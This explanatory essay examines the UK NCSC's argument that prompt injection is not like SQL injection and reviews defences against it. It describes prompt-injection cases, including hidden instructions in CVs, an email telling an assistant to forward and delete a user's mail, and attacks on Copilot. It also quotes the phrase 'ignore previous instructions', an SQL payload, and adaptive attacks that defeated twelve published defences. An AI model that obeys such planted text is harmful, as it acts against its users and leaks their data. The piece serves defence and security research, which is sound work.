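# The UK NCSC's argument that prompt injection is not like SQL injection

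## SQL injection, prompt injection and how they came to be compared

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is the British government's technical authority on cyber security. On 8 December 2025 it published a blog post titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, who signs as the NCSC's Technical Director for Platforms Research, objects to a comparison that many security professionals make. In SQL injection, an application's database treats text that somebody typed into the application as part of a command and runs it. Prompt injection affects large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In this attack, a model follows instructions in text that it was given only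 as material to work on. The two attacks look alike, and developers have long known how to stop SQL injection. David C argues that the fix for SQL injection depends on keeping instructions apart from data, which databases can do and LLMs cannot. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that people who build on LLMs should limit the damage an attack can do instead of waiting for a complete fix.

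### SQL injection and its cure

Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. When a visitor logs in or searches for something, the site's program composes a command that contains whatever the visitor typed. The lazy way to do this is to join pieces of text end to end. The software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gives a compact example, in which a program looks up a user like this:

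`"select * from users where username = '" + username + "'"`

If the visitor types `anna`, the database receives a request for every row of the table `users` in which the username is `anna`. The single quotation marks show where the name starts and stops. Suppose the visitor instead types a "username" that begins with a quotation mark of its own: `'; drop table users;`. Willison gives the resulting command as:

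`select * from users where username = ''; drop table users;`

The database now has two commands to run. The first looks for a user with an empty name, and the second deletes the whole table. (Strictly, the program would still add its own closing quotation mark at the end, and a real attack has to dispose of that leftover.)

The database worked as designed. It received a single string, with nothing to show who wrote which part, and parsed it by the rules of SQL. Under those rules, a quotation mark ends a name whether the developer or an attacker wrote it.

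A parameterised query removes the joining. The developer writes `select * from users where username = ?` and hands over the username separately. How this works inside varies from one database to another, but PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source system, does it in a way that is easy to follow. According to PostgreSQL's *Message Flow*, a chapter of its manual, a program may send a "simple query", which is a single string and may hold several commands divided by semicolons. That is the arrangement the attack above needs. Or the program may use the "extended" protocol, which has three main steps:

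1. A Parse message carries the text of the query, with placeholders where the values will go. The database analyses this text and stores the result as a prepared statement. The text may contain only one command, and a second one causes a syntax error.
2. A Bind message carries the values for the placeholders.
3. An Execute message runs the statement with those values.

By the time the database receives the malicious username in the second step, it has already analysed the SQL and settled that the command is a search comparing one column with one value. Nothing analyses the username as SQL. The database looks for a user whose name is exactly `'; drop table users;` and presumably finds nobody. It would treat any other string the same way, because the protection doesn't depend on what the string contains. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software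 security, says the database will tell code from data "regardless of what user input is supplied".

Escaping, the older remedy, gives much weaker protection. The developer still joins the strings but first rewrites any dangerous characters in the input, so that a quotation mark is treated as part of the name. OWASP strongly discourages this as a main defence because it depends on the details of each database and cannot be guaranteed to stop every attack. Willison says that with parameterised queries, the database driver (the software that connects a program to its database) does the quoting and escaping for the developer. That understates the protection in PostgreSQL's design, where nothing needs escaping because the value and the command are never in the same string.

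The guarantee has limits. A placeholder can stand for a value, but not for a table name, a column name or a sort direction, and OWASP advises developers to pick those from a fixed list in their own code. A parameterised query also doesn't check whether a visitor has a right to the record requested, so someone who types another person's account number may get that person's record without injecting anything. OWASP therefore also recommends giving each application's database account only the privileges it needs.

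On Christmas Day 1998 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* by rain.forest.puppy (1998), which showed that visitors to a website could "piggyback" their own commands onto the site's. Kerner (2013), in *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?*, identifies the writer as Jeff Forristal and the article as the first public discussion of SQL injection. A colleague of Forristal's had already told Microsoft, whose database the article used, but Microsoft had replied that it saw no problem. The article recommends escaping quotation marks, checking that numbers are numbers and, "best of all", passing the visitor's input as parameters to procedures stored in the database. The main defences were therefore in print from the start, although David C estimates that attacks kept rising until about 2010.

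### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

An application built on an LLM also combines text written by different people. David C's example is a tool for recruiters. The developer writes an instruction asking the model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and the program adds each candidate's CV beneath it. One candidate's CV looks ordinary to a recruiter but contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives both instructions in one prompt, and if it follows the hidden text, the candidate's data has worked as an instruction. David C's definition places the mistake in the application's design. Developers join their own instructions to untrusted content (any text that someone other than the developer or the authorised user could have written), then treat the answer as though a firm boundary had separated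 the two.

The example is realistic. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a purpose-built detector over about 200,000 real CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ and found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them. Kingery (2026) reports in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* that the number rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. It is unknown whether the injections got anyone an interview, because Zhang, Jiang and colleagues declined on ethical grounds to test this. Some candidates may have used a template without knowing what was hidden in it.

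More than 90% of the injected prompts in the study by Zhang and colleagues used no explicit instructions, which fits poorly with the comparison to SQL injection. Kingery mentions invisible keywords as one form of the practice. A hidden list of skills gives the model no instruction and, if it works, does so by making the candidate look better qualified. SQL injection requires the attacker to supply a real SQL command, such as `drop table`, which the database could in principle recognise as one. Most of these candidates supplied nothing so recognisable, and some of their CVs might not count as prompt injection under a strict definition that requires the model to follow the text as an instruction.

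The candidate in David C's example never uses the recruiter's system, so the attack is an indirect prompt injection. In a direct one, the attacker is the person typing to the model. Direct attacks may only coax a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, but they can do more harm when the application acts on the model's output. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, an NCSC post from August 2023, Martin R describes an attack on MathGPT, a tool that turned plain-language questions into code and ran it. A security researcher used prompt injection to get into the system that hosted the model and extract a secret key.

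*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the indirect form its name in February 2023. According to the paper, people had until then assumed that an attacker would prompt the model directly. But applications were starting to fetch web pages, emails and documents and put them into the prompt, so an attacker could plant text where a model was likely to retrieve it while answering somebody else's question. Greshake and colleagues showed this against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in the browser. The model followed instructions on the page that the user couldn't see. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. A direct attack on a chatbot often affects only the attacker's own session, whereas a planted instruction acts on another person's session, with whatever access that person has given the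 application.

### Where the comparison came from

The first known report of prompt injection was a private one that the AI security company Preamble sent to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. It concerned GPT-3, the LLM that OpenAI was then selling to developers. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May, and kept the flaw private until 22 September.

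The flaw was already public by then. On 11 September, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate an English sentence into French, but the sentence told it to ignore the request and write something else. GPT-3 followed the sentence's instruction, even when the developer's part of the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) credits Preamble's Jon Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with the first publication.

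Willison named prompt injection on 12 September and compared it to SQL injection, which he called "the obvious parallel", because developers were building GPT-3 prompts by joining strings, just as careless developers had built SQL commands. The parallel also suggested a remedy, a version of GPT-3 that would accept instructions and data as separate parameters and treat them differently. Willison wished for such a version but admitted he had no idea whether anyone could build it.

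The same post already contained two reasons to doubt that hope. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one of OpenAI's models accepted an instruction and an input separately, and that attacks placed in the input still worked. Separating them in the interface evidently did not make the model treat them as different kinds of text. Goodside tried something close to escaping, by putting the untrusted sentence in quotation marks within a fixed format, but Brian Mastenbrook found an input that appeared to get past that as well.

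The comparison spread within days. On 16 September the technology writer Donald Papp described the attack as "SQL injection in a nutshell", a line that HOLO's *Hacker Tricks GPT-3 into Claiming Responsibility for 1986 Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster* (2022) repeated the same day. That day, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, also drew the contrast that the NCSC would later draw. Willison knew how to beat SQL injection but not how to beat prompt injection reliably. A defence that worked in 99% of cases would not be enough, because somebody would eventually find an input from the other 1%. No amount of testing could show that such an input did not exist, and each new version of a model might bring new ones. Willison quotes another engineer, known as glyph, who went further, arguing that defences against the older attacks correct mistakes of syntax, and that prompts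 have no formal syntax in which to make a mistake. Willison still hoped that the companies behind the models would provide a clean separation, but now wanted research proving that it held.

That hope had mostly gone by 13 April 2023, when Willison added a note to the original post. He wrote that the "parameterized prompts" solution now appeared to be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on the current architecture of LLMs.

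The name stayed in use. Willison has since said, in a passage that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, that the analogy was about joining trusted and untrusted strings, and that an attack without such joining is not prompt injection. (Trying to get a model to break its own safety rules is jailbreaking.) On this account, SQL injection and prompt injection share a cause. David C disagrees with the analogy on whether they also share a remedy.

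### The NCSC's position in 2023

The NCSC had formed most of its view more than two years before the December 2025 post. On 30 August 2023 it published two posts that dealt with prompt injection. One of them, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* by David C, reported research suggesting that an LLM inherently cannot tell an instruction from the data supplied to help carry it out, and concluded that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology". It contrasted this with SQL injection, which the profession understands, knows how to solve and sees far less often than it once did. David C thought that testers of LLM applications might have to borrow from social engineering, the manipulation of people. The post already advised designing a system so that its owner could accept the worst thing the LLM had permission to do, for instance in a bank's chatbot.

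Martin R's post, published the same day as David C's, does not mention SQL injection. It defines prompt injection as something a user does, which covers only the direct form, although the bank example in David C's post was an indirect attack. Both writers agreed that no sure defence existed, and Martin R suggested putting a system of fixed rules on top of the model to block damaging actions. The 2025 post added the explanation that a model only predicts the next token. It also warned against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, where earlier the two had only been contrasted in passing.

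Press coverage has blurred this history. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), published the day after the December post, reported that the NCSC had said two years earlier that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", and had now realised it was even worse. Neither of the NCSC's August 2023 posts now contains that phrase, but it appears in the headline of a 2023 article from the security vendor ThreatDown, *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. ThreatDown's quotation of the bank example differs slightly from the text now on the NCSC's site, so the NCSC may have edited its post. An earlier version could conceivably have included the phrase, but a headline writer is the more likely source. The ThreatDown article also described prompt injection as "not very different" from familiar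 attacks such as SQL injection, a view David C had not expressed in August 2023 and called dangerous in 2025.

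## Why the NCSC says the SQL fix does not carry over, and what it forecasts

In 2023 the NCSC already suspected that prompt injection was inherent to LLMs. In the December 2025 post David C explains why it might be, in an argument with five steps:

1. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows all involve the same mistake. An attacker supplies data, and the system carries it out as an instruction. (In cross-site scripting, a web page includes an attacker's text and the visitor's browser runs it as code. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess can overwrite whatever controls the program's next move.)
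2. In each case the machine already handles instructions and data differently. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query.
3. The fixes enforce that difference. A parameterised query stops the database from ever interpreting the input as an instruction. Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), a feature of ARM processors, tags memory according to its purpose.
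4. An LLM has no such difference to enforce. Whether a piece of text is the developer's request or a candidate's CV, the model only predicts the next token from all of it.
5. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

The ARM example doesn't fit the argument very well. MTE gives a block of memory and the pointers to it matching tags, and detects when a program uses a pointer on a block with a different tag. That exposes many overflows, but it doesn't mark memory as instructions or data. Non-executable memory, which the processor can read but not run, is a closer example, and using it instead leaves the argument unchanged. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the cures for buffer overflows.

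### What next-token prediction rules out

The post doesn't give enough support for its step from "the model only predicts the next token" to "there may be no fix". Next-token prediction describes how a model produces text, and it puts no obvious limit on what the model can learn about text. For example, nothing in the design of an LLM separates French from English, yet a model trained on enough of both will almost always continue a French letter in French. A model might similarly learn to treat a command inside a CV as part of the CV and not as something to obey. David C knows that researchers are training models to do this, but objects that they are adding a concept of "instruction" and "data" to a technology that has neither. That may be so, but a learned distinction could still be reliable.

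The premise does show that nobody can guarantee the boundary. A parameterised query protects against every possible input by design, but there is no proof that a model's learned habit will, and, as Willison pointed out, testing cannot supply one. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) calculate in *SoK* that an attacker writing 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can choose from about 10^250 texts. They add that successful attacks are spread unevenly through that space and follow a fairly small number of strategies, so a defender can train against the known ones. Even so, attackers can keep trying, and real attackers learn from their failures. Even without such learning, if a model resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

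Narisetty and colleagues similarly argue that no amount of training or filtering inside the model can guarantee that it will refuse an injected instruction. They call this a structural claim. They reject the stronger claim that such defences always fail, since some keep the success rate of simple attacks low.

### The missing grammar

Narisetty and colleagues give a second reason for pessimism, similar to the one Willison quoted from glyph in 2022. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser separate code from data. Natural language has no grammar that allows this, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. "Send me the invoice by Friday" is an instruction if the user types it, but data if it appears in an email the user wants summarised. The words are the same in both cases, so no rule about wording can distinguish them.

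This explains why filters fail, but it doesn't quite explain why parameterised queries have no equivalent for LLMs, because parameterised queries don't rely on wording to identify data either. The database treats input as a value because of the message it arrived in. An LLM's developer could likewise label every token with its origin, without needing a grammar.

The lack of a formal grammar matters more for the instruction than for the data. Because SQL is a formal language, a database can determine what a command means before it receives the value. An instruction such as "Score whether this CV meets our requirements" can't be converted in advance into a fixed form that a program could store. The model interprets the request while it processes the CV, so the CV can always influence the result. Labels would identify who wrote each piece of text, but they would work only if the model followed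 them.

In his 2024 essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier adds that people want models to work this way. An LLM is useful partly because the text it receives changes what it does. For instance, an assistant that has to follow the steps in a manual must treat the manual's text as instructions, and a perfect barrier between instructions and data would interfere with that. Schneier still expects a researcher to separate the two one day. David C is less clear about whether the problem is permanent. He says in one place that "current" LLMs enforce no boundary, and in another that the technology inherently lacks one.

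### A deputy that can always be confused

David C suggests that developers might do better to think of the LLM as a confused deputy than to think of prompt injection as code injection. "Confused deputy" is an older term for a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file because it records charges there. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the accounts.

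Programmers can fix this, for example by requiring the user to supply a token that both names the file and grants permission to write to it. Narisetty and colleagues describe such tokens, which computer scientists call capabilities. The compiler then has no reason to use its own permission for a user's request, and a user without the right token cannot write to the file.

An LLM that handles email is in a similar position to the compiler. It is an agent, meaning an LLM system that can use tools to act, for example by sending messages. In Schneier's example, someone sends an email telling the assistant to forward the user's three most interesting recent emails to an outside address and then delete them. The sender has no access to the mailbox, but the assistant does, and it complies. The programmer has no faulty line of code to correct, because the assistant has to judge what its user would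 want from text that the attacker partly wrote. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable", meaning that developers can make the confusion rarer but cannot rule it out. He tells developers to assume that a successful attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow.

The term is a weaker fit for the recruiter's tool from earlier in his post, which may have no privileges worth exploiting. The tool produces a score, and the harm comes when a recruiter believes it.

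### The same family, with a different lesson

Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with SQL injection, which David C warns against. They treat it as the newest case of a single channel carrying both commands and data, and trace the problem back to the telephone network, whose history Schneier tells in more detail. In the 1960s AT&T sent its control signals along the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who could produce a 2,600-hertz tone could make free calls from a pay phone. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but that only stopped particular tricks. The problem went away in the 1980s, when a new standard called Signaling System 7 moved the control signals to a separate channel.

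Narisetty and colleagues conclude from the cases engineers have solved that "detection lost and structure won". Nobody solved SQL injection by getting better at spotting malicious input. In their table of injection vulnerabilities, they list the fix for prompt injection as "open".

This contradicts David C's advice about the comparison but supports his advice about building systems. Narisetty and colleagues agree that nobody can enforce the separation inside the model, and like David C, they conclude that developers must enforce limits outside it. He warns developers against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. Filtering input is also unreliable against SQL injection. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), CISA (the US government's cyber security agency) and the FBI call cleaning up user input brittle, and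 OWASP is just as wary of escaping. The comparison can therefore help developers by making them distrust filters, although it is dangerous if it leads them to expect a patch.

The history of injection attacks makes rules enforced outside an LLM sound like a more complete remedy than they are. Parameterised queries ended the confusion between instructions and data by separating them inside the database, where the confusion occurred. A rule outside an LLM leaves the model as likely as before to confuse the two, and only limits what happens next. Damianakis and Psounis make this point about even the strongest designs of this kind. Such a rule can stop an email from going to a stranger, but it has no obvious way to distinguish an honest CV score from a manipulated one.

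### How firmly the NCSC speaks

The post's wording varies in strength. David C writes that prompt injection will "very possibl[y]" never have a full remedy, and later that there is "a good chance" of this. The title is also tentative, with the phrase "may be worse". But he writes more firmly that with LLMs "the risk can't be mitigated", and that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, meaning one that is left after all protections are in place.

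Security professionals normally use "mitigate" to mean reducing a risk. In that sense, the claim that prompt injection can't be mitigated contradicts the post itself, much of which is about how to reduce the risk. David C evidently means that nobody can remove the risk entirely. Even that claim is stronger than his argument supports, though he introduces it with "I'd argue".

Press coverage mostly kept the firmer version of the claim. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* wrongly reports David C as arguing that detection, training and marking data are "doomed to failure". He called this work a vibrant area of research and recommended marking data as one way to make attacks harder. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* describes prompt injection and SQL injection as "categorically not the same" and says the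 only way to avoid prompt injection is to give up LLMs altogether. It attributes the second view to "most objective authorities", not to the NCSC, whose post says only that LLMs may be a poor choice where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* stayed closer to the original and kept the qualifier "there's a good chance".

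Damianakis and Psounis also overstate the NCSC's claim. They write that the field now broadly agrees that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable", and cite the NCSC among those who have said so.

The NCSC's own publicity also went beyond the post. David C ends by warning that "a similar wave of breaches may follow" if developers build applications without prompt injection in mind. The NCSC warns in its press notice, which the British trade association ADS reprinted as *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025), of breaches "exceeding those seen from SQL injection attacks in the 2010s" and lasting into the next decade. Computer Weekly's story makes the same claim but adds "probably". Nothing in the post supports a prediction that the new wave would be larger.

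### Is SQL injection now rare?

David C bases the forecast on the history of SQL injection. He writes that it peaked around 2010, that a decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and that it is "now rarely seen in websites". The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among its victims in the 2010s.

The main American ranking appears to contradict this. *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), published by the US non-profit MITRE in the same week as the post, ranks SQL injection second, behind cross-site scripting and up from third the year before. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), recorded SQL injection flaws rose by almost 1,000 in a year, in a dataset of 39,080 flaws of all kinds.

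However, MITRE's ranking is based on how many flaws people report and how severe they are, not on how often attackers use them. The number of reports rose for most types of flaw that year. The records also mostly concern software products that many organisations install, whereas David C was writing about websites. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* describes a separate ranking of the weaknesses behind 182 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. SQL injection is not in its top ten. In the main list, SQL injection has four known exploited flaws, against 20 for operating system command injection. MITRE cautions that some kinds of exploitation are harder to detect than others, and that scanning tools find some flaws more easily.

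The best evidence for David C's argument comes from OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications. It ranks injection as a whole fifth, down from third, and describes SQL injection as "low frequency/high impact". heise online's *Awareness for Web Security* attributes the decline to parameterised queries and to tools that write SQL for developers, many of whom no longer handle it at all.

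"Rarely seen in websites" is a fair description of SQL injection on the average site, but the flaw persists and can still do great damage. In their 2024 alert, CISA and the FBI called it "still a prevalent class of vulnerability", after attackers had used it against a single file-transfer product and affected thousands of organisations. In August 2026, CISA reviewed the flaws of the two previous fiscal years. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that injection flaws, a much wider group than SQL injection, were still among the avoidable errors behind a disproportionate share of attacks.

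SQL injection remained a problem for years after a complete fix was available, which is discouraging. CISA and the FBI note that MySQL has offered prepared statements since 2004. By David C's estimate, attacks peaked about six years later, roughly twelve years after *Phrack* had recommended parameters. The breaches of the 2010s happened because developers did not use the fix. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so developers must rely on careful design, which is harder to turn into a default.

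### The forecast against the record

David C uses the comparison with SQL injection in his forecast, though he otherwise warns against it, because he is comparing how people adopt the technologies, not how the attacks work. In both cases, developers put a vulnerable component into most applications before they understood the danger.

Attacks on real products had already gone beyond demonstrations when he wrote. Damianakis and Psounis list several that vendors have confirmed. The best known is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in which an attacker could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the victim clicking on anything. Another let an attacker run code through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. EchoLeak became public in June 2025, six months before the post, so it helps to explain the forecast but cannot confirm it. Each case is also a working attack, not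 a breach with known victims.

Planted instructions now appear on the open web, but they are rare. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. That is roughly a thousandth of the rate Zhang and colleagues found in CVs, where the writer has an obvious motive and a good idea of what software will read the text. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. The people who plant them are not always criminals. The Hacker News reported in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and for their operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said in December 2026 that it would stop.

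None of this amounts to a wave of breaches like that of the 2010s. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for LLM applications, published in August, ranks prompt injection first, as earlier editions did. But *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP argues that the count understates the risk because teams work hard against injection, so fewer clean cases reach the public databases. That is plausible, but we would also expect a low count if practitioners were overestimating the threat, and OWASP's explanation gives no way to distinguish between the two possibilities.

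A year is too short to test the forecast. If prompt injection took as long to peak as SQL injection did, counting from the first report in 2022, the peak would come in about 2034. Companies are adopting LLMs faster than they built websites on databases, so a wave could come sooner. The forecast also applies only if developers ignore the problem. If no wave comes, David C may have been wrong about the danger, or developers may have taken his advice.

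## Attempts to make models separate instructions from data

The forecast also depends on whether researchers can teach models to separate instructions from data, a distinction built into databases. David C names three approaches: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and marking which text is data. His objection that LLMs have no such distinction of their own applies most strongly to detection and least to ASIDE, a design not mentioned in his post that changes how a model represents data.

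### Detecting injections

The simplest detector is a list of forbidden phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which David C warns against because attackers can rephrase. Commercial detectors are usually small language models instead, trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks to classify each new text as safe or unsafe.

Such a classifier can catch rewordings that no list contains, but it has only learned what earlier attacks looked like. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which David C's post links to, found that many of the injections that got past detectors were not obviously harmful. Some read like routine office messages. A detector strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a lot of legitimate text.

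Two newer detectors look for signs that a text has misled a model rather than for suspicious wording, so they need no prior description of what an attack looks like. Data Sentinel tells a separate LLM to repeat a secret key and ignore whatever follows, then adds the suspect text. If the LLM fails to repeat the key, the text has evidently diverted it, and the system flags the text. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a plain request for a summary. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the retrieved content, rather than the user, probably prompted it. Both methods assume that an attacker cannot write a text that misleads the model in the real run but not in the test.

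### Training models to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that a model should rank text by its source, with the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then whatever the model retrieves from web pages or tools. The researchers trained a model on examples in which these conflict, and rewarded the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The model may follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher ones. It therefore has to judge whether instructions conflict, which a database never has to do.

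StruQ (Chen et al., 2024), short for "structured queries", borrows the SQL remedy. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately. Ordinary code removes any reserved markers from the data, then uses those markers to join the two parts, so an attacker cannot forge the point where the data ends. That part of the protection holds for every input, as it does in a parameterised query. But the model still receives one sequence of tokens and has to be made to respect the markers. Separate fields alone had not been enough in Niel Thiart's 2022 example. StruQ therefore trains the model on many examples with an instruction planted in the data, so that it learns to respond only to the instruction in its proper place.

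SecAlign, a successor from largely the same group, also shows the model what to avoid. Each training example has one answer to the real instruction and one to the planted instruction, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Both methods make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but neither gives it a rule that it must apply.

### Marking the data

Microsoft's Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues published in 2024, needs no training. The developer alters the untrusted text so that the model can identify its source throughout, and explains the alteration in the instructions. The mildest version puts delimiters around the text. A second inserts a special character between all the words. The third encodes the text in a format such as Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode but is unlikely to treat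 as a request. Hines and colleagues reported that Spotlighting cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result) from above 50% to below 2%. David C recommends marking and says that even putting outside content inside XML tags can help.

ASIDE, which Zverev and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the mark inside the model. An LLM first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. In an ordinary model, the word "approve" gets the same embedding in the recruiter's instruction as in a candidate's CV. ASIDE rotates the arrows of all data tokens by 90 degrees. Because they all rotate in the same way, the relations among them stay the same, which preserves most of the information about their meaning. After further training, the model can use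 the difference in direction to distinguish data from instructions. Zverev and colleagues found that this improved separation without making the model less useful, and made injections less successful even though they had not trained the model to resist attacks.

This undercuts David C's premise that an LLM makes no distinction between instructions and data "under the hood". The premise describes ordinary LLMs, but a developer can build a model that receives data in a different form from instructions. His conclusion is less affected, because a rotated embedding is still a label that the model has to learn to use.

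### Measuring separation

An attack success rate mixes two things, how well a model separates instructions from data and how good the attacks were. Zverev and colleagues tried to measure the first alone in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). They took ordinary tasks, each with an instruction and some data, and added a harmless extra request whose answer would be easy to spot. They ran each task twice, with the extra request once in the instruction and once in the data. A model that separates the two perfectly answers it in the first case and ignores it in the second. The score is:

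separation = (cases where the model answers the request in the instruction but not in the data) ÷ (cases where it answers the request in the instruction)

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 extra requests when they are in the instruction, and answers 600 of those 900 when they are in the data. It leaves 300 of the 900 unanswered in the data, so its score is 300 ÷ 900, or 33%. The other 100 requests are excluded so that the score doesn't count requests the model would have failed to answer anyway.

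None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested scored high. Careful prompting and extra training either helped little or made the models worse at their tasks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers of newer models mostly publish attack success rates instead. A high score doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate, because the extra requests in the test were not written to deceive. A model could ignore all of them and still obey an instruction that an attacker had worded carefully.

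### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against determined attackers. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero, but the original tests had mostly used static attacks (a fixed collection of known injections) or automated searches not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and revises until they work. In the automated versions, a program proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the scores to write better ones. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

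Two of the defences dealt only with jailbreaking, and both failed in at least 96% of cases. The other ten were meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separated inputs | Every case tested |
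| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the real instruction | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text diverts a test model | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of static attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%. The rates in the table come from different tests, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using them to rank the defences. In the StruQ test, for example, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase, which is easier than making an agent send an email.

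The StruQ result is the most directly relevant to the comparison with SQL. In most attempts against the trained models, the text that succeeded imitated a message from the system's developer. StruQ removes the markers from its data, which should leave an attacker no way to move such text out of the data section, but the model followed it anyway. StruQ's model could therefore be made to treat data as an instruction, whereas a database treats a value as a value even when it looks like a command.

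The Spotlighting result is harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues describe the method as marking trusted text, but Hines and colleagues marked the untrusted text, and David C describes it the same way. Nasr and colleagues also mention only delimiters, the mildest version, so their figure may be weak evidence about encoding. However, they saw no sign that any of the prompting defences changed which kinds of attack succeeded.

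The automated attacks had advantages that a real attacker might lack. The researchers put no tight limit on computing power, and against the classifiers their program could see the detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email usually cannot. But the human participants had only limited information and feedback, and they succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated. On a subset where the two could be compared, the humans together broke 100% of the scenarios and the automated search broke 69%. Security researchers also normally give attackers such advantages, because a defence that depends on an attacker's ignorance fails once the attacker learns how it works.

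Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences depend on how a model responds to the attacker's text, so the results aren't evidence against safeguards that ordinary code enforces outside the model.

### The developers' newer figures

The best evidence that the problem is shrinking comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training against a fixed set of attacks fails, and that in other fields only training that keeps generating new attacks has produced real robustness. OpenAI has since moved towards the second approach. It built GPT-Red, a model that specialises in finding successful attacks, and reports that training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections made it highly resistant to them.

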